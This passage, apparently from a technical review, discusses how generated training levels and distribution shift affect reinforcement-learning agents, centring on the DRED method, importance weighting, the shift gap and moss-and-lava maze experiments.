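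Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, estimate the ratio from samples alone. They train a classifier on a mixture of real and generated examples to output $c(x)$, the probability that example $x$ is real. Near any $x$, real and generated examples occur in the ratio $n_{\text{real}}\,p(x)$ to $n_{\text{gen}}\,q(x)$, where the $n$'s are the numbers of examples of each type. A perfect classifier's odds equal this ratio, which gives

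$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{real}}} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of real and generated examples, an example to which it assigns an 80% probability of being real gets a weight of 4, and one at 20% gets a weight of 0.25.

Grover and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and only 20 examples of each. A classifier reached 66.0% accuracy when trained on the real images and 44.3% when trained on generated images alone. Adding generated images to the real ones raised accuracy to 68.2% when the generated images were weighted, but left it at 66.0% when they were not.

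In a second test, Grover and colleagues predicted a policy's return from a learned model of a simulated robot's movements. On one task the true return was 14,170, the unweighted prediction was 8,417 and the weighted prediction was 9,372. The weights removed only part of the error, as they expect with an imperfect classifier. They also found that the classifier sometimes gave a good image a very low weight, perhaps because a speck revealed that it was generated.

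More recent work gets the weights from the generator's training. In *Generative Data Augmentation via Diffusion Distillation, Adversarial Alignment, and Importance Reweighting*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a fast image generator against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. They then use the discriminator's probabilities as weights when training a classifier. Accuracy rose with each stage of the method, and the method matched or beat augmentation with large text-to-image models, although it used only images from the task itself.

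Weighting cannot correct for levels where $q(x)$ is zero but $p(x)$ is not, because those levels never appear among the samples. If the generator never produces the 1/1000 kind, the agent gets no practice on it, whatever weights the other levels receive.

Weighting also works badly where $q$ is very small but not zero. If the generator produces that kind once in 100,000 levels, the correct weight is 100. A batch of 10,000 generated levels will then usually contain no example, and if it does contain one, that level will count as much as a hundred ordinary ones. Grover and colleagues reduce this variation between batches by raising the weights to a power below 1, but this corrects less of the bias.

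With only 512 real mazes, a flexible classifier can also memorise them and treat everything else as generated. It would then give low weights to all the new mazes, including good ones, and the designer would be back to training on the original 512. More generally, the classifier learns about $p$ only from the real mazes, so it cannot recover any part of $p$ that they leave out.

### An impossibility result

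No cleverer algorithm removes the need for assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved this for classification. Their learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from a target distribution, and it has to predict the target labels. They assume covariate shift, so the correct label for an input is the same under both distributions. They then add one of two further assumptions:

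- The two input distributions are close, in the sense that simple rules cannot tell them apart.
- Some simple rule predicts the labels well under both distributions.

Neither addition is enough. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some task meets the assumptions, yet the algorithm mislabels at least half of that task's target distribution with probability at least one half.

One of the proofs uses points along a line. The source distribution covers the odd-numbered points, all with the label 0, and the target distribution covers the even-numbered ones. The simple rules each cut the line at one place, so they cannot separate the interleaved points, and the two distributions count as close. The even points could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1. The learner's data are the same in both cases, so its predictions are too, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

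Ben-David and colleagues use a similar construction, two tasks with identical training data, to show that reweighting can fail. With enough data, weighting the source examples to match the target inputs cuts the error from 100% to almost zero on one task, but raises it from zero to almost 100% on the other. Learning is possible if both of the listed assumptions hold, even without covariate shift. But Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

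Training on generated levels avoids part of this problem. The simulator returns the correct reward in any level, so the agent never has to guess the equivalent of a label. But the designer still doesn't know $p$, so the argument from two worlds applies. Two target distributions can produce the same 512 mazes and differ elsewhere, and any fitting procedure will produce the same generator for both. Whether that generator suits a given target depends on whether the procedure's built-in assumptions are true of that target.

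### DRED's variational autoencoder

DRED relies on the assumption that new target levels resemble blends of known ones. Garcin and colleagues implement this with a variational autoencoder, which has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a level $x$ and outputs a normal distribution $e(z \mid x)$ over codes, where a code $z$ is a short list of numbers. It specifies this distribution by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the code. The decoder takes a code and outputs a probability distribution over levels, $d(x \mid z)$.

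Before the agent starts to learn, training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid x)}\big[\log d(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average should be over levels from $p(x)$, but the designer does not know $p$, so in practice it is over the 512 real mazes.

The first term inside the brackets rewards accurate reconstruction. The encoder produces a code for a real maze, and the term is high if the decoder, given that code, assigns a high probability to the original maze.

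The second term is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution for this maze is from a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$, usually a standard normal. For each number in the code it is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

which is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. It grows if the encoder places a maze far from the centre or gives it a very narrow range of codes. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each maze its own isolated code, and the decoder could memorise the 512 answers and produce nonsense for codes in between. The penalty makes the ranges overlap, so nearby codes have to decode to similar mazes.

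The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too high, all mazes get the same range of codes, so the codes carry no information about which maze to reconstruct. Garcin and colleagues used 0.0448, which gives much more weight to accurate reconstruction than to the penalty. When $\beta$ is 1, the objective is a lower bound on the average log-probability that the generator assigns to the real levels, so maximising it fits $q$ to the data. When $\beta$ is below 1, the objective may no longer be a lower bound.

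Garcin and colleagues tried 100 configurations of the model and kept the one with the highest objective value on validation levels. Log-probability on held-out levels is a reasonable way to compare generators when $p$ is unknown, because its average under $p$ equals a constant minus the divergence of $q$ from $p$. The constant depends on the unknown $p$, so the comparison can rank generators by how close they are to $p$ but can't measure the distance.

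The decoder makes each tile of a maze empty, moss, lava or wall. It then places the start and the goal on two different tiles that the agent can walk on. Every generated maze therefore has exactly one start and one goal, but there may be no path between them.

### From a code to a training level

A simple way to generate a maze would be to draw a code from $r(z)$ and decode it. Garcin and colleagues found that they got better mazes by interpolating between real ones. During training, DRED alternates between replaying levels from its buffer, which initially holds the 512 real mazes, and the following generative phase:

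1. The algorithm picks pairs of real mazes at random.
2. The encoder gives the means and standard deviations for both mazes in a pair, and the algorithm computes several intermediate values between them.
3. For each intermediate point, the algorithm draws a code from the corresponding normal distribution, and the decoder turns it into a new maze.
4. The agent plays the new maze without learning from it. The algorithm records whether the agent solves it and computes its value loss, the same score that Prioritised Level Replay uses.
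5. If the agent has solved the maze at least once, and its score is higher than that of the lowest-scoring generated maze in the buffer, the maze enters the buffer.

Step 2 keeps new mazes close to known ones. This makes out-of-context levels less likely, but it also limits the kinds of levels the generator can produce. If a kind of level is missing from the 512 mazes, blending two of them is unlikely to produce it.

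The test in step 5 is necessary because only a little over 70% of interpolated mazes are solvable. Solving a maze proves that a path to the goal exists. But the test also rejects solvable mazes that the agent has not yet solved, so early in training, when the agent is weak, the surviving mazes will tend to be easy.

The score then favours mazes with a high value loss. New mazes compete only with other generated ones for entry, so they do not have to outscore the real mazes. If $g(x)$ is the distribution that interpolation produces, the distribution of mazes that enter the buffer is roughly

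$$q_{\text{buffer}}(x) \propto g(x) \cdot P(\text{solved} \mid x) \cdot P(\text{score high enough} \mid x, \text{solved})$$

Only $g(x)$ comes from the fitted model, and it differs from the distribution the objective was fitting because the codes are interpolated instead of sampled from $r(z)$. The other two factors depend on the agent and change as it learns. The autoencoder therefore makes the generated mazes resemble the target family, but nothing in the procedure makes their proportions match $p$. DRED limits this mismatch with a separate mixing coefficient, which controls how often the agent plays mazes from the whole buffer instead of only the real ones.

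Each training run for the generator took only about 25 minutes on a laptop with a graphics processor. The encoder treats a maze as a graph in which each tile is a node, so the same design could handle levels that are not grids. An expert who suspects that moss, lava and the goal are related could build that assumption into the model by adding links between those tiles.

### Generators that ignore the target

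Most methods for generating levels are not designed to approximate $p$. Domain randomisation, for example, draws each parameter from a range the designer chooses. Garcin and colleagues' version for the mazes randomly places the start, the goal and up to 60 tiles of moss, wall or lava.

Robust PLR uses the same random generator but trains the agent only when it replays high-scoring levels from the buffer. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) introduced it as a variant of Prioritised Level Replay. The agent plays each new random level only so that the algorithm can score it. The score estimates regret, so the method searches the simulator's whole range, including out-of-context levels, for levels on which the agent could do better.

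ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds small random edits. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the algorithm randomly changes the levels on which the agent has just trained, estimates the agent's regret on the changed levels, and uses the estimates to refine the buffer. In the mazes, an edit has five steps. Up to three change a randomly chosen tile to another type, and the last two restore the start or the goal if an earlier step removed it.

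Even if ACCEL starts from real mazes, it can drift away from the target, because its small edits accumulate. The training mazes have 225 tiles, and after 75 rounds of three random changes, only about 37% of the tiles would be untouched. Nothing in the procedure keeps moss near the goal, so the pattern gradually disappears. Selecting for high regret may speed this up, since an agent that has learned to follow moss will do badly on mazes where moss is misleading.

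*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) criticises both robust PLR and ACCEL for relying on random samples to create levels. A learned generator can search more efficiently, but its results depend on what it learns from. PAIRED, an earlier method, trains a generator to create levels on which one agent gets a higher return than another, and uses the difference as an estimate of regret. This discourages impossible levels, on which neither agent can get any reward, but not out-of-context ones. CLUTR (2023) uses a variational autoencoder, as DRED does, but Garcin and colleagues point out that it is trained on randomly sampled level parameters. Its codes therefore describe what the simulator can build and contain no information about which levels will occur in use.

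### Learned generators since 2025

Recent generators are more capable, but many are still designed to produce useful levels rather than probable ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) presents DEGen, which builds a level while the agent explores it, creating only the parts the agent is about to see. The generator receives feedback throughout the episode instead of one score at the end, but that feedback is still an estimate of regret and doesn't reward resemblance to a target distribution.

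Diffusion models offer another way to produce realistic levels. They learn to remove noise added to real examples, and can then turn pure noise into a new example step by step. *ADEPT* (2025) uses such a model to create training environments for robots. The starting noise affects which environment the model produces, so ADEPT searches for noise that produces the environments that would improve the policy most. The diffusion model is meant to keep the environments realistic, while the search changes how often each type appears. DRED's score produces a similar shift.

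Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, also use a diffusion model, but theirs simulates how a student agent's test results would change after training on a given level. A teacher agent learns from these simulated results which levels to create. Its reward is the student's total improvement on a fixed set of evaluation levels, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Li and colleagues draw the evaluation levels at random from the simulator's range. A designer with real levels could use those instead, which would tie the teacher's reward to the target distribution without a model of $p$.

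Other work trains the generator on more real data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) fitted diffusion models to medical images, including images without a diagnosis. A classifier cannot be trained directly on unlabelled images, but a generator can learn from them what real images look like. For tissue samples from three hospitals, they had about 456,000 labelled images and 1.8 million unlabelled ones. Adding generated images and varying their colours raised accuracy on a hospital outside the training data by 7.7 percentage points. For levels, Garcin and colleagues suggest using datasets of indoor scenes, city maps and protein-docking problems, although these are much smaller than text or image datasets.

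A designer can also match one measurable property of the target without modelling all of it. *SceneBloom* (2026) generates furnished indoor scenes for training agents to find objects. The agents were tested on real scans, with buildings and types of object they had not seen in training. Agents trained further on the 142 real scans they already knew found the object in 47.57% of attempts. Agents given the same amount of further training on generated scenes reached 48.57%, or 49.50% when the generator added obstructions to match the difficulty of real buildings. These differences are small, but they show that generated scenes can be at least as useful as more practice on a limited set of real ones.

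## How much harm does an imperfect generator do?

Generated levels can teach an agent behaviour that is wrong for the target levels. The generalisation gap does not measure this harm, so Garcin and colleagues also used the shift gap when they compared training methods on the moss-and-lava mazes.

### The shift gap

The shift gap is the agent's average return on levels as training samples them, minus its average return when every original training level counts equally:

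$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \Lambda} P_\Lambda(i)\,V_i(\pi) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} V_i(\pi)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the buffer, which may include generated levels, and $P_\Lambda(i)$ is the probability of sampling level $i$ from it during training. $V_i(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ on that level, and $L$ is the set of original training levels.

Suppose an agent trains on two genuine mazes, A and B, and a generated maze G with lava around the goal. It plays G 80% of the time, and A and B 10% each. It has learned the behaviour that suits G, so it scores 0.9 there and 0.2 on each of the others. Its average return is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$ in training and 0.2 on the genuine mazes, so the shift gap is 0.56.

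Suppose this agent also averages 0.2 on held-out target mazes. Its generalisation gap is then zero, because that metric compares two sets of genuine levels and the agent does equally badly on both. By definition, the two gaps together account for the whole drop from training to use:

$$\text{held-out return} = \text{return in training} - \text{shift gap} - \text{generalisation gap}$$

In the example, this is $0.2 = 0.76 - 0.56 - 0$. Calculating the shift gap doesn't require held-out levels, which is useful when genuine levels are scarce.

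The shift gap can be positive without harm when training favours easy levels. If an agent scores 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B, and training plays A three-quarters of the time, the shift gap is $0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1$, even if no policy could do better on either maze. A shift towards hard levels can make the gap negative. If the agent scores the same on every level, the gap is zero however far the distribution has moved.

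In an earlier version of the study, *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) called the metric the over-generalisation gap. They compared the failure to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### Falling training scores in Miner

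The generalisation gap can be misleading, as Garcin and colleagues' results for the Procgen game Miner show. With 200 training levels, uniform sampling averaged 12.6 on those levels and 9.3 on new ones, a gap of 3.3. Value-loss replay averaged 11.3 and 9.6, a gap of 1.7. Of the 1.6-point reduction in the gap, 1.3 points came from lower training scores and only 0.3 from higher scores on new levels.

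Lower training scores accounted for 1.3 of the 1.6 points, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The rise of 0.3 on new levels was not statistically significant. The pattern was stronger in another game, StarPilot, where replay cut the gap from 5.3 to 0.7, and lower training scores accounted for 4.2 of those 4.6 points.

Adding more Miner levels also narrowed the gap under replay by lowering training scores, and did not raise test scores any further. The shift gap matched the drop in training score relative to uniform sampling, within measurement error.

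### The moss-and-lava experiment

Procgen builds each level from a random seed, so an experimenter cannot specify what a level contains. Garcin and colleagues ran their main experiment in Minigrid, a simulator where they could set every tile.

They made the target mazes with wave function collapse, an algorithm that extends a small sample pattern into a large layout with the same local structure. They placed the goal at random and the start at the median walking distance from it. They then placed moss on walkable tiles and lava among the obstacles, with probabilities that depended on the distance to the goal.

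The agent sees two tiles to each side and four ahead. The reward for reaching the goal is higher the faster the agent gets there, up to a maximum of 1, and it gets nothing if it runs out of time. Its network has a memory, so it can use earlier observations.

The agents trained for 27,000 updates and then faced three sets of new mazes:

- 2,048 held-out mazes, made in the same way as the 512 training mazes.
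- 448 edge cases, which follow the moss-and-lava rule but use 14 layout patterns absent from the training mazes. Moss is two to five times scarcer, and in half of these mazes lava is also two to five times more common.
- 216 large mazes, with nine times the area of the training mazes.

Uniform sampling and Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) used only the 512 genuine mazes. Domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL used only mazes they generated. DRED used both the genuine mazes and mazes generated by its autoencoder.

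### Why a reversed rule is harmful

Suppose the agent reaches a fork with moss on one side. The goal is on the mossy side 80% of the time in the target mazes, but only 20% of the time in some generated mazes. If the fork looks the same in both, the agent can't tell which rate applies until it finds the goal, when the clue is no longer useful.

If a share $r$ of the training mazes reverses the rule, the goal is on the mossy side with probability

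$$0.8(1-r) + 0.2r = 0.8 - 0.6r$$

If no mazes are reversed, the mossy side is right 80% of the time and the other side 20%, a difference of 60 percentage points. If 30% of the mazes are reversed, the mossy side is right 62% of the time and the other side 38%. Following moss is still the better choice, but its advantage drops to 24 points, so the agent has a weaker signal to learn from. Once more than half the mazes are reversed, the best policy in training is to avoid moss.

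Mazes with randomly placed tiles are less harmful because they weaken the lesson without reversing it. If moss is uninformative in a share $r$ of the mazes, the probability is $0.8 - 0.3r$, which never falls below one half.

A generator that looks for difficult levels could reverse the rule by always putting lava near the exit. This example comes from *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by the research group behind DRED.

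If the agent could tell from something else in the maze which rule applied, it could in principle learn both rules and use each in the right place. An obviously artificial maze might therefore mislead the agent less than a convincing one, though the agent would also learn less about the target from practising on it.

### Returns on new mazes

The table gives mean returns, with standard deviations across training runs for the new mazes.

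| Method | Training mazes | Held-out mazes | Edge cases | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 0.92 | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.06 |
| Prioritised Level Replay | 0.92 | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.93 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.37 | 0.38 ± 0.22 | 0.37 ± 0.21 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| ACCEL | 0.27 | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
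| Robust PLR | 0.24 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

DRED's imperfect generator did more good than harm here. On held-out mazes, DRED's return was 1.2 times that of Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), the next best of these methods, and its agents solved 95% of the mazes, compared with 79% for PLR. Methods that ignored the target distribution did much worse than uniform sampling from the 512 genuine mazes, and robust PLR's return was only about a third of uniform sampling's.

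The differences were larger on the harder sets. On edge cases, DRED's mean return was twice that of domain randomisation, the next-best method. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was more than three times as high. DRED's agents solved 46% of the large mazes, compared with 16% for domain randomisation.

These comparisons leave out a variant of DRED that replaced the autoencoder with ACCEL's random edits. It scored 0.77 on held-out mazes, not significantly below DRED's 0.82, so the fitted generator may account for only part of DRED's advantage.

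### Measuring the shift in the mazes

Garcin and colleagues also measured how far the mazes used in training had moved from the genuine ones. For each maze, they recorded how often each type of tile occurs at each walking distance from the goal. They averaged these profiles over the mazes as training sampled them, giving a distribution $P$, and over the 512 genuine mazes, giving $Q$. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

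$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the two profiles are identical and grows as they become more different. A reversed moss rule would raise it, because moss would then be common at the wrong distances. The next table gives all three metrics at the end of training.

| Method | Generalisation gap | Shift gap | Divergence |
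|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Prioritised Level Replay | 0.24 | −0.07 ± 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.00 | 0.16 ± 0.20 | 0.42 |
| ACCEL | −0.02 | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Robust PLR | −0.01 | 0.18 ± 0.45 | 0.46 |

ACCEL shows most clearly why the generalisation gap is not enough. Its agents had a generalisation gap close to zero, but they scored only 0.27 on the genuine training mazes. Their shift gap was 0.66, so they averaged about 0.93 on the mazes that ACCEL gave them and had learned those very well, but not the target task.

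The shift gap is less informative for the other methods. Robust PLR's gap varied so much between runs that its average of 0.18 is compatible with zero, and domain randomisation's gap stayed low for most of training. Both methods had a large divergence and poor held-out returns, so a small shift gap does not show that a generator is safe.

Except for uniform sampling, the methods fall in almost the same order by divergence as by held-out return. Prioritised Level Replay used only genuine mazes but had a larger divergence than DRED, so its choice of levels shifted the distribution more than DRED's generated mazes did. Uniform sampling had no divergence, but overfitting kept its held-out return below DRED's.

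### Limits of the maze evidence

Garcin and colleagues designed the experiment to expose distribution shift. They chose a target whose main clue can point the opposite way in other mazes, and an agent that cannot see the goal from the start. They argue that realistic targets are also small, structured parts of what a simulator can produce. That is plausible, but it does not show how often a generator would reverse an important clue in practice.

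The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the moss rule. Domain randomisation places tiles at random, whereas the target mazes have layouts extended from sample patterns. Agents trained on random mazes may therefore have failed partly because they had little practice with such layouts. A cleaner test would keep the layouts fixed and change only where the moss and lava are.

The experiments also lack a comparison with an agent trained on an unlimited supply of genuine mazes. DRED scored 0.82 on held-out mazes. Without the other agent's score, we can't tell how much of the remaining shortfall comes from generator errors and how much from the difficulty of the mazes. Garcin and colleagues have released their code and 1.5 million base layouts, so other researchers could run this comparison.

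The number of runs is also small and somewhat unclear. The main results list five runs per method, but an appendix lists three for each baseline. The baselines used settings that earlier researchers had tuned on grid mazes of similar size. Garcin and colleagues tuned DRED's generator but did not tune its agent further.

DRED, then called SSED, also led in the 2023 version by Garcin and colleagues, which used three runs, 200 held-out mazes and 100 large ones. Its return on held-out mazes was 1.25 times the next best. The ranking of the other methods was less stable. Prioritised Level Replay had the second-highest mean return on edge cases in 2023, but domain randomisation was second in 2024, only 0.02 ahead of Prioritised Level Replay.

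### Results from other tasks

The closest later tests by another group support fitting the generator to target examples, but the gains are smaller. In *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross cluttered maps. They fitted a variational autoencoder to a limited set of reference maps, and a teacher agent chose codes for generating new maps on which the robot would have high regret. With a fixed probability, training used a reference map instead.

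The robot succeeded on 81.85% of attempts on unseen maps. This was 6.8% higher than with CLUTR, whose generator is not fitted to the target, and 6.5% higher than with an expert's curriculum built from the reference maps. A follow-up paper, *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reported a 6.1% higher success rate than earlier methods for a four-legged robot in confined spaces.

The target in both studies was still a procedural generator standing in for the real world. The comparison with CLUTR changes the teacher as well as the generator, because only Wang and colleagues' teacher takes the robot's past results into account.

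The difference is probably smaller in part because the wheeled robot's inputs include the direction of the goal and a laser scan of its surroundings, so it does not depend on a clue that could mean the opposite in another map.

Methods that ignore the target can also do well if the target is broad enough. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. Eight terrain parameters, such as slope and stair height, define each level. For each combination of robot and test set, the top group was the best method plus any others that were not significantly worse.

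ACCEL was in 11 of the 20 top groups, while domain randomisation over the full range was in none. On held-out terrain, one robot, the Unitree Go1, succeeded 45.1% of the time after training with ACCEL and 30.2% after domain randomisation. The test terrains used the same kinds of features as the training levels, so ACCEL had no narrow target distribution to drift away from. Its poor results in the mazes therefore reflect a mismatch with the narrow target there, not a general weakness of the method.

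How much an imperfect generator helps or harms also depends on how much genuine data the designer has. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, tested this with individual steps of play instead of whole levels. Their agents learned to play a version of the video game Pong from recorded steps, either alone or with an equal number of steps generated by a learned model of the game.

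With 50,000 recorded steps, the generated data raised the success rate from 22.8% to 36.6%. With 150,000, the rate was 72.6% with generated data and 77.4% without, though the margins of error overlap. With 250,000, the two rates were practically equal. If levels behave the same way, a generator that helps with 512 real mazes could be useless or even harmful with many thousands.

Pitis and colleagues got better results from a generator that recombines pieces of recorded experience. For example, it can combine the ball's movement from one recorded step with a paddle's movement from another, provided the ball and paddle do not interact. With 50,000 recorded steps and an equal number of recombined ones, agents succeeded 66.6% of the time. The generator still helped with 250,000 recorded steps, raising the success rate from 78.2% to 85.0%.

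However, increasing the generated data from three recombined steps per genuine step to five lowered the success rate at all six dataset sizes, usually by less than the margin of error. Pitis and colleagues attribute the decline to distribution shift.

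## Why is the harm greater early in training?

Garcin and colleagues report that out-of-context levels did the most harm early in training. DRED therefore starts with only the genuine mazes and raises the mixing coefficient steadily from 0 to 1. They give no measurements of the harm at different stages, and the main support for the claim is a comparison between two variants of DRED. The schedule made a large difference in that comparison, but the result does not show that timing was the reason.

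### Two schedules for one generator

EL-DRED and ACCEL-D both start with the 512 genuine mazes and create new ones with ACCEL's random edits instead of the autoencoder. EL-DRED raises the mixing coefficient from 0 to 1 during training, while ACCEL-D keeps it at 1 throughout. Garcin and colleagues state that this is the only difference, although the table of settings in their appendix lists neither variant.

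| Measure | EL-DRED | ACCEL-D |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the genuine training mazes | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.11 |
| Return on held-out mazes | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.16 |
| Return on edge cases | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.34 ± 0.17 |
| Return on large mazes | 0.27 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.11 |
| Held-out mazes solved | 89% | 57% |
| Shift gap | −0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.16 |
| Divergence from the genuine mazes | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |

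Training on uniformly sampled genuine mazes alone gave a score of 0.67 on held-out mazes, so adding edited mazes helped under one schedule and hurt under the other.

### Timing or amount?

A coefficient that rises evenly from 0 to 1 averages 0.5. Over the whole run, ACCEL-D therefore gave the source that includes edited mazes twice as much weight as the method with the rising coefficient did. ACCEL-D would still perform worse even if an edited maze did the same harm at every stage of training.

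The schedule also seems to have changed the mazes themselves. By the end of training the coefficient was 1 in both variants, so both sampled by the same rule, yet ACCEL-D's divergence was still almost twice as high. This is probably because ACCEL edits mazes the agent has recently played, and most of those are genuine while the coefficient is low, so edits accumulate faster when it is 1. Faster accumulation would fill the buffer with worse mazes even if the agent were equally vulnerable at every stage.

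DRED's autoencoder always starts from pairs of genuine mazes, so its errors cannot accumulate in this way. Running the autoencoder version with the coefficient held at 1 would be a cleaner test, but Garcin and colleagues do not report that experiment.

A constant coefficient of 0.5 and a reversed schedule that falls from 1 to 0 would help separate the timing of exposure from its amount, because both have the same average as the steady rise. If early exposure matters most, the reversed schedule should do worst of the three, despite the advantage of finishing on genuine mazes. An experimenter could remove that advantage by giving every agent the same final period on genuine mazes. Preparing one stock of edited mazes in advance would keep their quality the same across schedules.

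The appendices contain neither control. Garcin and colleagues tried more than one mixing schedule on Procgen, but the coefficient in those experiments mixed two ways of scoring genuine levels. Their measurements of distribution shift do not settle the question either, because in all the methods the shift appeared early and stayed fairly stable. The agents with the most distorted early training therefore generally had the most distorted later training too.

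### Overfitting to early experience

Experiments in other settings suggest several reasons why early exposure could matter more. One is the primacy bias, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) defines as a tendency to overfit early experiences, which damages later learning.

Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic, a method that stores past steps and keeps learning from them. Normally the agent's network gets one update per step, but here they paused after 100 steps, updated the network 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, the agent had still not recovered.

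An agent with nine updates per step also performed badly, but its later data were good enough to learn from. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a fresh network, that network improved rapidly. Periodically resetting part of the network helped too. For an agent that learned robot control from images, resets raised the interquartile mean score from 569 to 762. Resets brought no major benefit on a task where the ordinary agent already succeeded consistently.

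DRED's agent is less exposed to this problem because it uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In DRED's experiments, PPO made five passes over each batch of new experience and then discarded it, so the agent cannot keep training on steps from the start of the run. The robot's early experience was also genuine, and the damage came from having so little of it. The most similar danger for DRED is overfitting to the 512 genuine mazes, and its schedule increases that danger by keeping generated mazes rare at first. Extending primacy bias to generated levels is an inference, since the primacy bias experiments used a fixed environment for each task.

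### Critical learning periods

An image classification experiment in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) separated the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The researchers blurred every training image for a limited period, then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur.

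They then fixed the length of the blurred period at 40 epochs and varied only its starting point. The network was most sensitive at around epoch 30, while it was still improving rapidly, and later blur had little or no effect. The same design would work for generated levels. Each agent would train on them for one period of the same length, starting at a different point in training.

The harm also depended on the type of error. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels early in training did no lasting damage, and replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that pictures contain no fine detail, while a network trained on noise learns nothing about pictures.

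A generated maze with a misleading moss rule looks much like a genuine one, but its moss indicates something different. This difference is arguably closer to a shuffled label than to a blurred picture, so by analogy the agent should recover once it gets enough genuine mazes. The analogy is loose because an agent that has learned the wrong rule also explores different places and therefore collects different experience.

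*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduces the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. In these networks, the effect depends mainly on the network's depth and the structure of the data, which suggests that its strength in one task does not reliably predict its strength in another.

The damage may also be easier to repair than it first appeared. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blurring experiment while shrinking the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by 3% per epoch. After 140 epochs the rate would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.0014, so the network could make only small changes when the sharp images arrived. Restoring the original rate at that point almost closed the gap. A shrinking rate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Achille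 and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate.

Pawlak also tried corrupting only some classes of image. After training on clean data, the network still tended to mistake other images for members of those classes, even when its overall accuracy was high. A generator that is wrong about one kind of level might likewise leave a fault that doesn't show up in the average return.

### Loss of plasticity

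A network's plasticity is its ability to keep learning from new data. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that agents of the kind DRED uses can lose plasticity across several environments and forms of distribution shift. Continual remedies worked better than occasional ones in that study. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many measurements correlate with the loss, but researchers have not clearly identified its cause.

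The maze results show little sign of a general loss of plasticity. ACCEL-D's agents appear to have learned their own mazes about as well as EL-DRED's agents learned theirs. Their returns on the mazes as training sampled them, calculated by adding the shift gap to the return on the genuine training mazes, were 0.81 for ACCEL-D and 0.82 for EL-DRED. However, the shift gaps vary considerably between runs, and one set of mazes may have been easier than the other. The main difference was how closely each set of mazes resembled the target.

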